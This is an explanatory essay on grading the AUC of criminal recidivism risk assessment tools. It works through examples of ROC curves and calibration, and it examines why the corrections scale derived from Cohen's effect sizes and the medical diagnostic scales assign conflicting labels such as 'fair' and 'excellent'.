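# Grading the AUC of criminal risk assessment tools: what "fair", "good" and "excellent" mean and why the cut-offs are disputed

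## What the AUC measures and what a verbal grade adds to it

Courts, prisons and probation services use risk assessment instruments, which turn facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into a score or category for the likelihood of reoffending. Researchers usually summarize the accuracy of such a tool with the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is .5 for a tool that ranks people no better than chance and 1 for a tool that ranks them perfectly. They often add a verbal grade, but the same AUC can get different grades on different scales. In *Starke County*, a validation report for Indiana's courts, Lowder, Foudray and colleagues (2022) call any AUC of .71 or higher "excellent". Scales adopted from medical testing, with boundaries at round numbers, rate an AUC of .72 as only "acceptable" or "fair" (meaning middling, not just or equitable). The grades differ because the scales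 were developed in different fields to answer different questions.

### The tools and their users

Most of these instruments are fairly simple checklists. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use around the world appear to rely on older statistical methods. They found only one working example of advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Indiana's pretrial tool, the subject of the Starke County report, has seven items: age at first arrest, recent warrants for missing court, earlier jail stays, employment, stable housing, recent drug use and a severe drug problem. The maximum score is 9. A score of 0 to 2 means low risk, 3 to 5 moderate and 6 or more high.

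Such scores are used at nearly every stage of a criminal case. At the bail stage, judges in much of New Mexico see the Public Safety Assessment. It consists of two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new criminal activity, plus a yes-or-no flag for violence (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025, *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*). Local frameworks then translate the scores into release conditions, so two people with identical scores can face different conditions in different places. Judges and probation officers use the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, a questionnaire from the 1990s. In US federal prisons, the PATTERN tool affects who can earn credits toward earlier release (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023, *The Misuse of AUC*).

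These tools usually predict a new arrest or conviction, so a "reoffender" in this literature is a person with such a record, which is not the same as a person who has committed a crime. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on the limits of predicting rare violence, lists among its limitations that rearrest may partly reflect how closely the police watch someone.

### From cut-offs to a curve, and from a curve to pairs

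Suppose a tool sorts 300 people into three groups of 100, with predicted reoffending risks of 20%, 40% and 60%, and exactly the predicted share of each group reoffends.

| Group | Predicted risk | Reoffend | Do not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 20 | 80 |
| Medium | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| High | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| All 300 | | 120 | 180 |

The numbers are round but plausible. A Florida State University study, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021), tested a commercial tool on people who left jail before trial in 2009. Within 12 months, police had rearrested 18.1% of the low-risk group, 38.4% of the medium-risk group and 61.0% of the high-risk group.

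To act on the scores, a court needs a decision cut-off, the score above which it treats a person as high risk. If it flags only the high group, it catches 60 of the 120 reoffenders, so the tool's sensitivity (also called the "true positive rate" or "recall") at this cut-off is 50%. The court also flags 40 of the 180 people who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 22%. If it flags the medium group as well, sensitivity rises to 83% and the false positive rate to 56%. Both rates are zero if the court flags nobody and 100% if it flags everybody.

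The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these pairs of rates, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. In the example it has four points joined by straight lines. If a tool's scores were unrelated to reoffending, lowering the cut-off would pick up reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate, so the curve would follow the diagonal and leave half the square beneath it, an AUC of .5. A perfect tool would identify every reoffender before its first false positive, so its curve would go straight up the side and then along the top, with the whole square beneath it, an AUC of 1. Values below .5 occasionally occur and mean that a tool ranked non-reoffenders above reoffenders slightly more often than the reverse.

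The area under the example's curve is .685. The same figure can be calculated in a way that is easier to interpret, by pairing every reoffender with every non-reoffender (120 × 180 = 21,600 pairs) and checking whether the reoffender in each pair was in the higher group.

- The 60 reoffenders in the high group outrank the 140 non-reoffenders in the two groups below, which gives 8,400 pairs. The 40 in the medium group outrank the 80 non-reoffenders in the low group, another 3,200. So the tool ranks 11,600 pairs correctly.
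- In 6,400 pairs both people sit in the same group (1,600 low, 2,400 medium, 2,400 high). These are ties, and each counts as half.
- In the other 3,600 pairs the non-reoffender ranks higher.

The AUC is (11,600 + 3,200) / 21,600 = 14,800 / 21,600 = .685. If one reoffender and one non-reoffender are picked at random, there is a 68.5% chance that the reoffender has the higher score, counting each tie as half. The same calculation for the Florida groups gives about .69. Singh (2013), in *Predictive Validity Performance Indicators in Violence Risk Assessment*, describes a blindfolded clinician drawing one score from each of two hats. The first hat holds the scores of people who went on to be violent, and the second holds everyone else's. The AUC is the chance that the score from the first hat is higher.

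### Why .685 is not "68.5% of predictions correct"

A judge is never in that clinician's position. The judge has only one defendant to assess, and nobody knows which hat that person's score belongs in. Whether a prediction about the defendant is correct depends on the decision cut-off, which the AUC leaves out. The example is repeated below, one cut-off at a time. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who go on to reoffend.

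| Whom the court flags | People flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 0% | none | 60% |
| High group | 100 | 50% | 22% | 60% | 67% |
| Medium and high groups | 200 | 83% | 56% | 50% | 60% |
| Everybody | 300 | 100% | 100% | 40% | 40% |

All four rows have the same AUC, and none has 68.5% in the last column. In the third row, a court that flagged the medium and high groups would classify 180 of 300 people correctly, the same number as if it ignored the tool and predicted that nobody would reoffend. So an AUC above .5 does not mean that a tool makes fewer mistakes than always predicting the more common outcome. Singh warns against reading it that way.

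A tool with a higher AUC can make fewer correct predictions than one with a lower AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues construct an example with ten people, five of whom reoffend. One tool has an AUC of .84 and gets 60% of its predictions right, while another has an AUC of .64 and gets 80% right. The second tool's AUC is lower because it ranks one reoffender at the very bottom and one non-reoffender at the very top, but it ranks the other four reoffenders above the other four non-reoffenders, so it gets only two predictions wrong.

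The share of correct predictions is still not a better measure than the AUC. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that if fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time but useless. They also consider the choice of cut-off a normative matter, and say this is why researchers like a measure that does not require one.

### What a ranking leaves out

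In the example 120 of 300 people reoffend, so the base rate, the share of the whole group that reoffends, is 40%. The AUC does not depend on it, because the calculation always takes one person from each side. The positive predictive value depends on it heavily. Suppose only 30 of the 300 reoffended, and the high group still held half of the reoffenders and 22% of everyone else. The AUC would stay at .685. But the court would now flag 15 reoffenders and 60 other people, and the positive predictive value would drop from 60% to 20%. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* gives approximate figures for an AUC of .70: about 70% of flags are correct when half the group reoffends, about 25% when a tenth does and about 10% when the base rate is 3%. (Real tools are not quite so tidy. Singh notes that sensitivity itself tends to rise with the base rate.)

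Specialists disagree about whether the AUC's independence from the base rate is a fault. Helmus and Babchishin (2017), in *Primer on Risk Assessment and the Statistics Used to Evaluate Its Accuracy*, argue that risk is a matter of degree, that measures made for yes-or-no diagnosis do not suit it, and that predictive values often reflect the base rate more than the tool. Singh thinks predictive values arguably matter more for practical decisions. In his hypothetical towns, 99% of the people labelled high-risk in Dangerville turn violent, compared with 1% in Peaceton, and it would be odd to treat the label the same way in both. I don't think these positions conflict, because the base rate should be left out when judging how good the scale is but has to be considered when deciding whether to detain someone labelled high-risk.

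Both sides agree that the AUC also has a gap, because it measures only discrimination, which is one of the two parts of predictive accuracy. Discrimination here is how well the scores rank reoffenders above non-reoffenders, and has nothing to do with unequal treatment. The other part is calibration, which is how closely the reoffending rate a tool predicts for a score matches the rate researchers then observe at that score. The example tool has perfect calibration, since it predicted 20%, 40% and 60% and those were the observed rates.

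Halving every prediction, to 10%, 20% and 30%, leaves the ranking unchanged, so all 21,600 pairs come out as before and the AUC is still .685. But the predictions now add up to 60 reoffenders when there are 120. A court that detained everyone with a predicted risk above 50% would have held 100 people under the old predictions and would hold none under the new ones. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues do the same with a tool that ranks people perfectly. Its AUC stays at 1 while people move into the wrong risk category.

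Singh gives a hypothetical example using the Static-99, which scores men convicted of sexual offences from 0 to 12 and counts 6 or more as high risk. One of 100 men reoffends. He scored 5, and the other 99 scored from 0 to 4. The AUC is a perfect 1.00, even though none of the men scored high enough to count as high risk.

Readers need to know both how well a tool discriminates and how well it is calibrated, but they are mostly told only the first. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance's practitioner guide, *What is Validation?*, introduces both but describes discrimination as the criterion that evaluators most typically use. Rossegger, Endrass and colleagues (2014), in *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, observed that many studies had checked how well such tools discriminate and few had checked calibration. Twelve years later, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still find that very few studies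 report calibration measures. Among the exceptions are Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), who tested a tool called OxRec for both discrimination and calibration, at cut-offs fixed in advance, in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*.

### Three questions behind one word

A verbal grade adds a judgment to the number. Few judges or prison managers know whether an AUC of .685 is high, and a grade of "good" seems to settle the question. But "good" can describe at least three things: how large the difference in scores is between people who reoffend and people who do not, how the tool compares with others, and whether it is good enough to act on.

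The scale in the Starke County report was originally built on the question about size. Its boundaries come from conventions for small, medium and large differences between two groups. Severson and colleagues take their benchmarks from the same reference as the Indiana report, a review by Desmarais and Singh (2013) called *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings in the United States*. Severson and colleagues describe an AUC of .713 as a large effect and as "good" discriminative ability, where Indiana's wording would make it "excellent". "Large" describes the gap between two sets of scores, and nothing in the arithmetic justifies going from that to "good" or "excellent", which sound like approval.

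Evidence can show how a tool compares with others, but the answer depends on which others. A 2022 review by Seena Fazel and colleagues, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, found AUCs from .57 to .75 in independent studies with more than 500 people, so .72 would be near the top of that range. In an older meta-analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, .72 is well above the average of .66 for general offending, equal to the average for violent offending, and slightly below the average of .74 for sexual offending. A tool can also rank high because the others predict poorly, so outperforming most alternatives is a good reason to prefer it to them but not much of a reason to detain anybody.

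Most people outside the field probably take "excellent" to mean that the tool is good enough to act on. Researchers sometimes use verbal grades in this sense too. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a review of 11 studies, reports "good to excellent" validity and then, in the same abstract, "acceptable accuracy". Whether accuracy is acceptable depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. In the example, lowering the cut-off to include the medium group would flag 40 more people who would reoffend and 60 more who would not. That may be fine if they get a text message about a court date, but terrible if they are jailed.

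Singh measures the second case with the "number needed to detain", which is how many flagged people a court would have to hold to prevent one of them from offending. In the example it is 1.7 for the high group and 2.5 for the medium group. He adds that how many is too many is a moral rather than a statistical question, which makes it hard to write standard guidelines for reading the figure.

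## Grades derived from Cohen's effect sizes

The scale that American corrections agencies cite most often has grade boundaries near .56, .64 and .71. These numbers come not from research on crime but from Cohen's textbook on planning psychology experiments, which gave default values for small, medium and large differences between groups. A 2005 paper published a table for converting such differences into AUCs, and a 2013 review of prison and probation tools labelled the results "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Most of this derivation is sound arithmetic, but the change of wording from "large" to "excellent" is its weak point.

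### What Cohen meant by "large"

Jacob Cohen wrote *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988) to help psychologists work out how many people a study needs, which depends on how big a difference they are looking for. He measured the difference with d, the gap between two group averages divided by their common standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread around the average). If reoffenders average 58 points on a tool, non-reoffenders average 50, and the standard deviation in both groups is 10, d is .8. Because d is not measured in points, it can be compared between a tool that runs from 0 to 9 and one that runs from 0 to 54.

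Researchers working with a new measure often have no idea what d to expect. For them, Cohen suggested .2 as a small effect, .5 as medium and .8 as large. The choice strongly affects how many people a study needs. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real effect, his shortcut formula gives about 390 people per group for a small effect, 63 for a medium one and 25 for a large one.

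Cohen illustrated the values with everyday comparisons. Girls of 15 and 16 differ in height by about .2, girls of 14 and 18 by .5, and girls of 13 and 18 by .8. He also put the average IQ gap between people with a PhD and typical college freshmen at about .8. All his examples compare groups, and none involves a tool for predicting what one person will do.

Cohen was more cautious about these conventions than most people who cite them. He called defining them "fraught with many dangers", because the definitions are arbitrary and readers may take "large" as absolute when it is relative. He recommended the values only where researchers had no better basis for an estimate. By the second edition the conventions had spread far beyond sample-size planning, and in a closing chapter he wrote that they had "no more reliable a basis than my own intuition". He still defended them, arguing that every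 convention is arbitrary and that the most anyone can ask is that it not be unreasonable. He had tried to match the effect sizes that behavioral scientists typically find.

Cohen also insisted that the meaning of an effect depends on its context. A rise in survival from 45% to 55% is small on his scale, though most people would think it important. But he called an entrance exam that accounts for 20% of the variance in freshman grades "no great shakes". Of the examples in that discussion, the exam is the most like a risk assessment tool, since both score individuals to predict how they will do later. In Cohen's table of equivalents, 20% of the variance corresponds to a d of 1.0, which converts to an AUC of .76, though the match is loose because the table is for two groups and grades are continuous. Still, Cohen was unimpressed by a predictor that corrections agencies would now grade "excellent"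 or close to it.

### How a gap in scores becomes an AUC

Marnie Rice and Grant Harris, who studied violent reoffending, had a practical problem. Follow-up studies reported accuracy in different statistics, so readers could not easily compare them. Their 2005 table lists AUCs beside the matching values of d. Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, explains how they built it. They took 137 AUC values, looked up each one in printed tables of the bell curve to get a z-score, and multiplied by the square root of 2. In the other direction, the formula is

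AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average.

The √2 arises because the AUC compares the scores of one randomly drawn reoffender and one randomly drawn non-reoffender. For the tool with averages of 58 and 50, the reoffender's score minus the non-reoffender's is 8 on average. Each score has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 100, and the variances of two independent scores add up, so the difference has a variance of 200 and a standard deviation of about 14.1, which is 10 × √2. The reoffender has the higher score whenever the difference is above zero. Zero lies 8/14.1 = .566 standard deviations below the average difference, and 71.4% of a bell curve lies above that point, so the AUC is .714.

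| Cohen's label | d | Share of non-reoffenders who score below the average reoffender | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | .2 | 57.9% | .556 |
| Medium | .5 | 69.1% | .638 |
| Large | .8 | 78.8% | .714 |

The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose the reoffenders' standard deviation is 14 and the non-reoffenders' is still 10. Dividing the gap of 8 points by the non-reoffenders' standard deviation still gives a d of .8, but the differences within pairs now have a standard deviation of 17.2, and the AUC drops to .68. Salgado gives a version of the formula for unequal spreads, though he considers equal spread a reasonable assumption in many cases.

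Few risk tools produce scores that follow a bell curve either, since many have only a handful of possible scores. The three-group tool in the previous section is an extreme case. If its groups count as 1, 2 and 3 points, reoffenders average 2.33 and non-reoffenders 1.78, which makes d about .72. The formula gives an AUC of about .695, whereas counting the pairs gave .685. An error of .01 would be harmless in most uses, but it can move a tool across a grade boundary.

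According to Salgado, Rice and Harris's table gives z, d and a correlation for each AUC. Rice and Harris did not grade these AUCs, and they urged researchers and practitioners to describe effect sizes with numbers rather than verbal labels.

### Four words for the converted numbers

Eight years later, Desmarais and Singh did attach labels. They reviewed American evidence on recidivism tools for the Council of State Governments Justice Center, which advises states on criminal justice policy, and found 53 studies covering 72 samples. The studies reported accuracy in several ways, including correlations and odds ratios, so they needed a common scale. They graded each tool's median result "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". In a note under their table, they explain that they anchored the grades to Cohen's d and took the AUC values from Rice and Harris's calculations.

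Later reports have copied or adjusted the bands. *A Review of Brief Risk Assessment Tools* (Sarver, Prince and colleagues, 2015), from the University of Utah, kept the four labels but recalculated the boundaries. Two California reports, Sonoma County's *Sonoma SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2023) and Sacramento County Probation's *Sacramento SB 36 County PSA Validation* (2022), cite the 2013 review but print slightly different numbers.

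| Grade | Range of d, Desmarais and Singh | Exact AUC conversion | AUC, Desmarais and Singh | AUC, Sarver and colleagues | AUC, Sonoma County and Sacramento County Probation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | under .20 | under .556 | under .55 | under .56 | under .55 |
| Fair | .20–.49 | .556–.638 | .55–.63 | .56–.63 | .55–.63 |
| Good | .50–.79 | .638–.714 | .64–.71 | .64–.71 | .64–.70 |
| Excellent | over .80 | .714 and above | .71–1.00 | .72 and above | .71–1.00 |

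In the 2013 table, an AUC of .71 is both "good" and "excellent". In the d column, "good" stops at .79 and "excellent" starts above .80, so Cohen's own value of .80 has no grade. The counties removed the AUC overlap by ending "good" at .70 and the Utah team by starting "excellent" at .72, so an AUC of .71 is "excellent" in Sacramento and "good" in Utah.

Utah's version is closer to Cohen's benchmarks. An AUC of .71 converts to a d of .78, which falls in the "good" range of the 2013 table's d column, and .72 is the lowest two-decimal AUC that converts to a d of at least .8. The 2013 bands also grade an AUC of .55 as "fair", although it converts to a d of .18, which is less than Cohen's "small". These discrepancies are small, but because the boundaries are fixed, they can change a tool's grade.

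Cohen's three values divide the range into four bands, and he had no word for the lowest. The four words Desmarais and Singh use for the AUC bands also appear, in the same order, in another table on the same page. That table, adapted from a source by Cicchetti, grades how closely two raters agree when they score the same person. It seems likely that Desmarais and Singh took the words from there, though they do not explain the choice. Words of approval suit agreement between raters quite well, because two officers who score the same file should get the same answer, so more agreement means a better procedure. Cohen's values describe the gap between two group averages, which has no such target.

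The captions of both tables describe the bands as criteria for "practical significance", meaning whether a result matters in practice. That is a stronger claim than Cohen made for his values. Readers of the review could not easily judge the results themselves, because Desmarais and Singh printed only the grades and offered the detailed statistics on request.

Desmarais and Singh still drew cautious conclusions. They found that no tool was consistently more accurate than the others, that most had been evaluated in only one or two American studies, and that the tools' developers had often done those studies. The Justice Center was more confident in its guide for policymakers, which has the same main title as their report, *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings*. It asked whether such instruments reliably predict recidivism and answered "resoundingly: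 yes". Desmarais and Singh published a journal version of their report with Johnson in 2016, *Performance of Recidivism Risk Assessment Instruments in U.S. Correctional Settings*, but the California counties still cite the 2013 report for their bands.

### The step from "large" to "excellent"

Written out in full, the reasoning behind an "excellent" grade goes like this:

1. The tool has an AUC of .71 or more.
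2. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of .71 corresponds to a d of about .8.
3. Cohen called a d of .8 large.
4. So there is a large gap between the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders.
5. A tool with a large gap between the two groups is an excellent tool.
6. So the tool is excellent.

A validation study reports the AUC, which can be converted mathematically to Cohen's d under assumptions that can be checked. Cohen's convention can then classify the gap between the scores of reoffenders and non-reoffenders as large by the standards of behavioral science. But none of these sources supports the claim that a large gap makes a tool excellent. Cohen thought the importance of an effect depended on its context, and Rice and Harris advised against verbal labels altogether.

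By Cohen's figures, when d is .8, a decision cut-off halfway between the two groups' average scores puts 65.5% of reoffenders above it and 65.5% of non-reoffenders below it. The tool therefore misses about a third of the reoffenders and flags about a third of the people who would not have reoffended. To call that excellent, someone has to judge that a third is few enough for the decision at hand, and that judgement can't be derived from a default for sample sizes or a conversion formula.

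A defender of the grade could reply that "excellent" only means excellent for this kind of work. People are hard to predict, and a tool that reaches .71 is doing well. That may be true, but the evidence for it would be the AUCs of other tools, and Cohen's .8 is not a summary of those. He meant his values for researchers with little or no earlier data, and by 2013 Desmarais and Singh had 72 samples. They could have graded each tool by where it stood among the rest. (With so few studies per tool, those rankings would admittedly have been shaky.)

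The top grade also covers a very wide range, from .71 to 1.00, which is more than half the distance between chance and perfection. A tool that ranks 29 of every 100 pairs wrongly therefore gets the same grade as one that ranks them all correctly. This doesn't matter when planning a study, because researchers who expect a very large effect need few participants.

"Poor" is easier to justify. The 2013 bands apply it to AUCs below .55, where the scores hardly separate the two groups. A court can't sensibly treat people differently according to their scores unless the scores separate them, so an AUC near .5 counts against almost any such use, whatever the stakes. A high AUC meets that requirement but isn't enough on its own to justify the use.

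Even so, a weak predictor can be useful if it is used often enough. Cohen recounts the psychologist Robert Abelson's finding that differences in batting skill explain about a third of 1% of the variance in whether a major-league player gets a hit in a single turn at bat. Skill still matters because a season has thousands of turns. Similarly, a pretrial agency that scores thousands of people a year may gain a good deal from a tool with a modest AUC. A defendant is affected by only one of those scores, so the agency and the defendant could agree on every number and still disagree about whether the effect is large.

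### What the scale does well

The scale has advantages over leaving each author to choose an adjective. Its boundaries come from a published convention that predates the tools' validation studies, so a developer cannot move them to suit a result. Anyone with the formula can check them, as the Utah team did, and their boundaries came out within about a hundredth of the originals. The AUC also suits a scale of this kind. Smithson's *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve* explains that several statisticians recommend it as an effect size because it ignores the base rate, depends only on the order of the scores (both covered in the previous section), and is little influenced by extreme scores.

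The strongest practical argument for these grades is that they make results easier to compare. When Sarver and colleagues reviewed short screening tools for Utah's criminal justice commission, the studies they found used five different statistics, so they needed common thresholds to compare the results. Cohen's defense of conventions applies here too, since a shared scale with arbitrary boundaries may be more useful to readers than many scales that individual authors choose.

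Most of these advantages come from the AUCs, though, not the grades. When a study gave only odds ratios for several risk categories, the Utah team rebuilt its dataset from the published counts and calculated the AUC, but printed the grade instead because they thought it easier to read. When studies of the same tool had different grades, the team reported the most common one, so three studies with AUCs of .63, .64 and .64 would appear simply as "good". Reviewers who want words could use "small", "medium" and "large", which would allow the same comparisons without suggesting approval.

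### From one review to "established benchmarks"

In their December 2025 report on New Mexico's use of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), Severson and colleagues wrote that they had interpreted AUCs by "established benchmarks in the criminal justice discipline". They described earlier results from the Albuquerque area, with AUCs from .58 to .69, as fair to good. These benchmarks are widely used and come from the 2013 review, but an AUC of .58 is not stronger evidence because agencies have called it fair for twelve years.

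Some of the repetition comes from a small group of researchers. Desmarais and Lowder, the first author of the Indiana report, also worked on *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, the review that reported "good to excellent" validity. *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, January 2025) uses the same four labels in a study of 4,570 cases in which the court released people without bail. It rates the PSA's score for missing court "poor" and its score for new arrests "fair".

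Here the grades affect what the county should do. Zottola and colleagues say that the "poor" score does not distinguish between people at lower and higher risk, while the "fair" score does. They recommend that the county stop using the "poor" score to set release conditions and use it, if at all, to offer voluntary help with getting to court. They also cite racial and gender differences in how the score performs as a reason. The recommendation looks sensible, but saying that a score does or does not distinguish turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question, and on the 2013 bands the dividing line would be an AUC of .55.

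The same report summarizes twelve earlier validations of the PSA in a table that gives grades but no AUCs. Of the 33 grades in the table, 2 are "excellent", 18 "good" and 13 "fair". Under the 2013 bands, AUCs of .64 and .70 are both "good", and a "fair" AUC can be only .01 below a "good" one. R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, compared tools in the same way. It lists the PSA as a "fair-to-good" predictor of pretrial success and the federal courts' tool as "good-to-excellent". A reader cannot tell from these grades how far apart the two tools are.

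In California, the grades have become part of complying with the law. A 2019 statute requires pretrial agencies to validate their tools with "scientifically accepted methods", but its definition of validation sets no minimum accuracy. The state's Judicial Council had to report on four tools and used what it called "a common metric". Its *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool Validation* (2021) concluded that all four scored in the "good to excellent ranges" for nearly every outcome. The later reports from Sonoma and Sacramento contain an identical sentence about the "common metric" and name Desmarais and Singh as its source.

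Agencies also began to treat the grades as a standard for tools to meet. The Connecticut Sentencing Commission's *Connecticut Pretrial Tool Assessment Report* (2019) notes that the AUCs of pretrial tools sometimes fall short of what "an excellent, good, or even fair tool" requires. The grade now described the tool itself, whereas Cohen's label had described the difference between two averages. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research Summary* (2021), from the organization that publishes the PSA's scoring rules, gives AUCs from .55, labeled "fair", to .68, labeled "good". It describes the PSA's scales as generally above an "acceptable threshold for accuracy in the criminal justice field". An AUC of .55 corresponds to a d of .18, which is smaller than the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls.

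## Grades taken from medical testing, and how the scales conflict

Medicine also grades the AUC, but much more harshly than American corrections agencies do. Diagnostic scales usually set their boundaries at .70, .80 and .90, well above those of the effect-size scale. There is little evidence for the boundaries of either kind of scale. But the two kinds are used to answer different questions, so a tool can accurately be called "excellent" on one and "fair" on the other. This conflict matters when a court treats either word as advice.

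### From radar screens to medical tests

The ROC curve comes from radar work during the Second World War. Operators had to decide whether a blip on the screen was an enemy target, a friendly ship or noise, and signal detection theory gave researchers a way to measure how well they did it. Medicine recognized the method's usefulness only in the 1970s, according to *The Area Under an ROC Curve*, a teaching page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Doctors face a similar problem when they decide whether a high reading on a blood test means disease or ordinary variation.

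John Swets, a psychologist who worked on signal detection, used the area under the curve to compare medical imaging with weather forecasts, lie detectors and aptitude tests, among other things, in *Measuring the Accuracy of Diagnostic Systems*, a 1988 article in *Science*. He considered areas between .5 and about .7 to show rather low accuracy, those between about .7 and .9 to be useful for some purposes, and anything higher to show rather high accuracy.

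Swets gave a reason for his lowest band, whereas most later scales come with no reasons for theirs. He argued that when the AUC is below about .7, sensitivity is never much higher than the false positive rate, whatever the decision cut-off. Under the bell-curve model from the previous section, the best cut-off at an AUC of .60 catches 57% of people with the condition and wrongly flags 43% of those without it. At .70 the figures are 64% and 36%, and at .90 they are 82% and 18%.

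Swets was right that a low AUC means a small gap between the two rates, but the gap grows steadily through .70, from 26 percentage points at an AUC of .68 to 32 points at .72. Whether 26 points is "not much" and 32 is enough depends on what the test is for. Swets allowed for this with the phrase "useful for some purposes", which leaves the reader to work out which purposes.

### A textbook rule and a school report card

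The most widely quoted diagnostic scale comes from a statistics textbook, *Applied Logistic Regression* by David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow. Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several facts about a person, and developers have used it to build many risk assessment tools. *Plotting ROC curves*, a help page from the Medical Research Council's CBU in Cambridge, lists the bands from the 2000 edition: .70 to .80 is "acceptable", .80 to .90 "excellent" and .90 or above "outstanding". The page gives no label for values between .50 and .70, where many criminal justice tools fall.

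The 2013 edition, written with Rodney Sturdivant, labels everything from .5 to just under .7 "poor", according to *Discrimination and calibration of models predicting risk*, a University of Vermont blog post. The post's author copied out the labels because "I have to look this up every time", which suggests that the words are hard to work out from the numbers. The textbook presents its bands as general guidelines, and neither summary mentions a study or calculation behind them.

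Researchers still use these bands, sometimes with reservations. Hamad, Monchka and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging multigenerational health data to enhance mental disorder risk prediction*, followed 109,359 people in Manitoba, Canada, from the age of 18. They used the health records of each person and their parents and grandparents to predict who would later be diagnosed with a mental disorder. They graded their AUCs by the textbook bands but noted that the thresholds "are not universally standardized". Their fullest model had an AUC of .69 for any mental disorder and .70 for mood and anxiety disorders. The margins of error overlap (.68 to .70 and .69 to .72), but .69 falls in the "poor" band and .70 in the "acceptable" one.

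The other common diagnostic scale comes from school grades. UNMC offers "the traditional academic point system" as a rough guide to the accuracy of a diagnostic test. MRC CBU's copy of the scale labels an AUC of .90 to 1.00 "excellent", .80 to .90 "good", .70 to .80 "fair", .60 to .70 "poor" and .50 to .60 "fail". American schools use the same boundaries for the grades A, B, C, D and F. A handout from Albert Einstein College of Medicine also starts "excellent" at .90, under the heading "What is a 'good' AUC value?"

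The comparison with school marks makes some sense. If each exam question showed a student one sick and one healthy patient and asked which was sick, the student's mark would be the AUC. But a student who guessed every answer would get about half of them right, so a mark of 75 is only halfway between guessing and perfection. Most teachers would not treat it like a 75 on an essay. The mark also depends on how hard the pairs are to tell apart. Teachers often grade difficult exams on a curve, but the school-mark scale for AUC has no such adjustment.

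A blood test for the hormone T4, used to detect an underactive thyroid, has an AUC of .86, which UNMC calls "good". UNMC also describes a rule for predicting strep throat from four findings, which are fever, swollen glands, a coating on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. The rule resembles a risk assessment tool because the doctor counts the findings. Its AUC was .78 among patients in Virginia and .73 in Nebraska, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Both values are "fair" by school marks but would be "excellent" on the corrections scale.

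### Round numbers without a clear origin

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, concluded that the medical thresholds have "no clear origin" and no scientific basis. They attributed the choice of .7, .8 and .9 to digit preference, the habit of favoring round numbers. Their larger concern was that researchers might be tempted to inflate their results to reach these targets. They also cited an earlier review of the labels in 58 papers, which recommended presenting AUCs without labels.

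Their account fits the school-mark scale well. UNMC says openly that it took the boundaries from exam grades, so their origin is fairly clear, but it has nothing to do with medicine. Swets's lower boundary is slightly better justified, since he connected it to the shape of the curve, but his argument would support .68 or .73 equally well.

White and colleagues quote three published scales to show how they disagree. Two are the textbook bands and the school marks. On the third, an AUC of .6 to .7 is "acceptable", .7 to .8 "fair", .8 to .9 "good" and above .9 "excellent". "Acceptable" is worse than "fair" on this scale, and it covers AUCs that are "poor" in the 2013 textbook.

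White and colleagues also give examples of what they consider potential spin in medical abstracts, including a paper that described AUCs below .75 as "excellent". An Indiana or California agency could call an AUC of .72 "excellent" and cite Desmarais and Singh's 2013 review. White and colleagues were not writing about criminal justice, and the agencies were following a published convention. But a reader who knows only the medical scales could reasonably suspect the agencies of exaggerating.

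### How .70 became a standard for COMPAS

Companies that sell risk assessment tools have their own labels. Northpointe developed COMPAS, the commercial tool in the Florida study described earlier. The company's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes a tool's accuracy as "modest to moderate" if its AUC is .65 to .69, and "moderate to strong" if it is .70 to .75.

Northpointe gives no source for either band. The guide cites Hosmer and Lemeshow's textbook for some of the methods used to develop the tool, but it doesn't use the textbook's labels, under which an AUC of .70 to .75 would be only "acceptable".

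Northpointe's bands closely fit its own results. The guide's table lists 19 AUCs, from .650 to .742, for seven samples in Michigan, New York and California. All 19 fall within the range Northpointe labels, and it gives no label to AUCs outside that range. Twelve are .70 or above, and the company concludes that its scales "generally fall into the moderate to strong range". Under the textbook's 2013 bands, those 12 would be "acceptable" and the other seven "poor". Under the corrections scale, nine would be "excellent" and ten "good" if "excellent" starts at .71. This doesn't show that Northpointe chose its boundaries to suit its results, but without a source for them, readers cannot rule that out.

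Six years later the company, by then trading as equivant, treated one of these boundaries as a general standard. An article in *Science Advances* had reported that a scale with only two questions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant replied that the findings confirmed COMPAS's "good predictability". It also wrote that the tool matches "the increasingly accepted AUC standard of 0.70" for well-designed criminal justice tools, again without naming a source.

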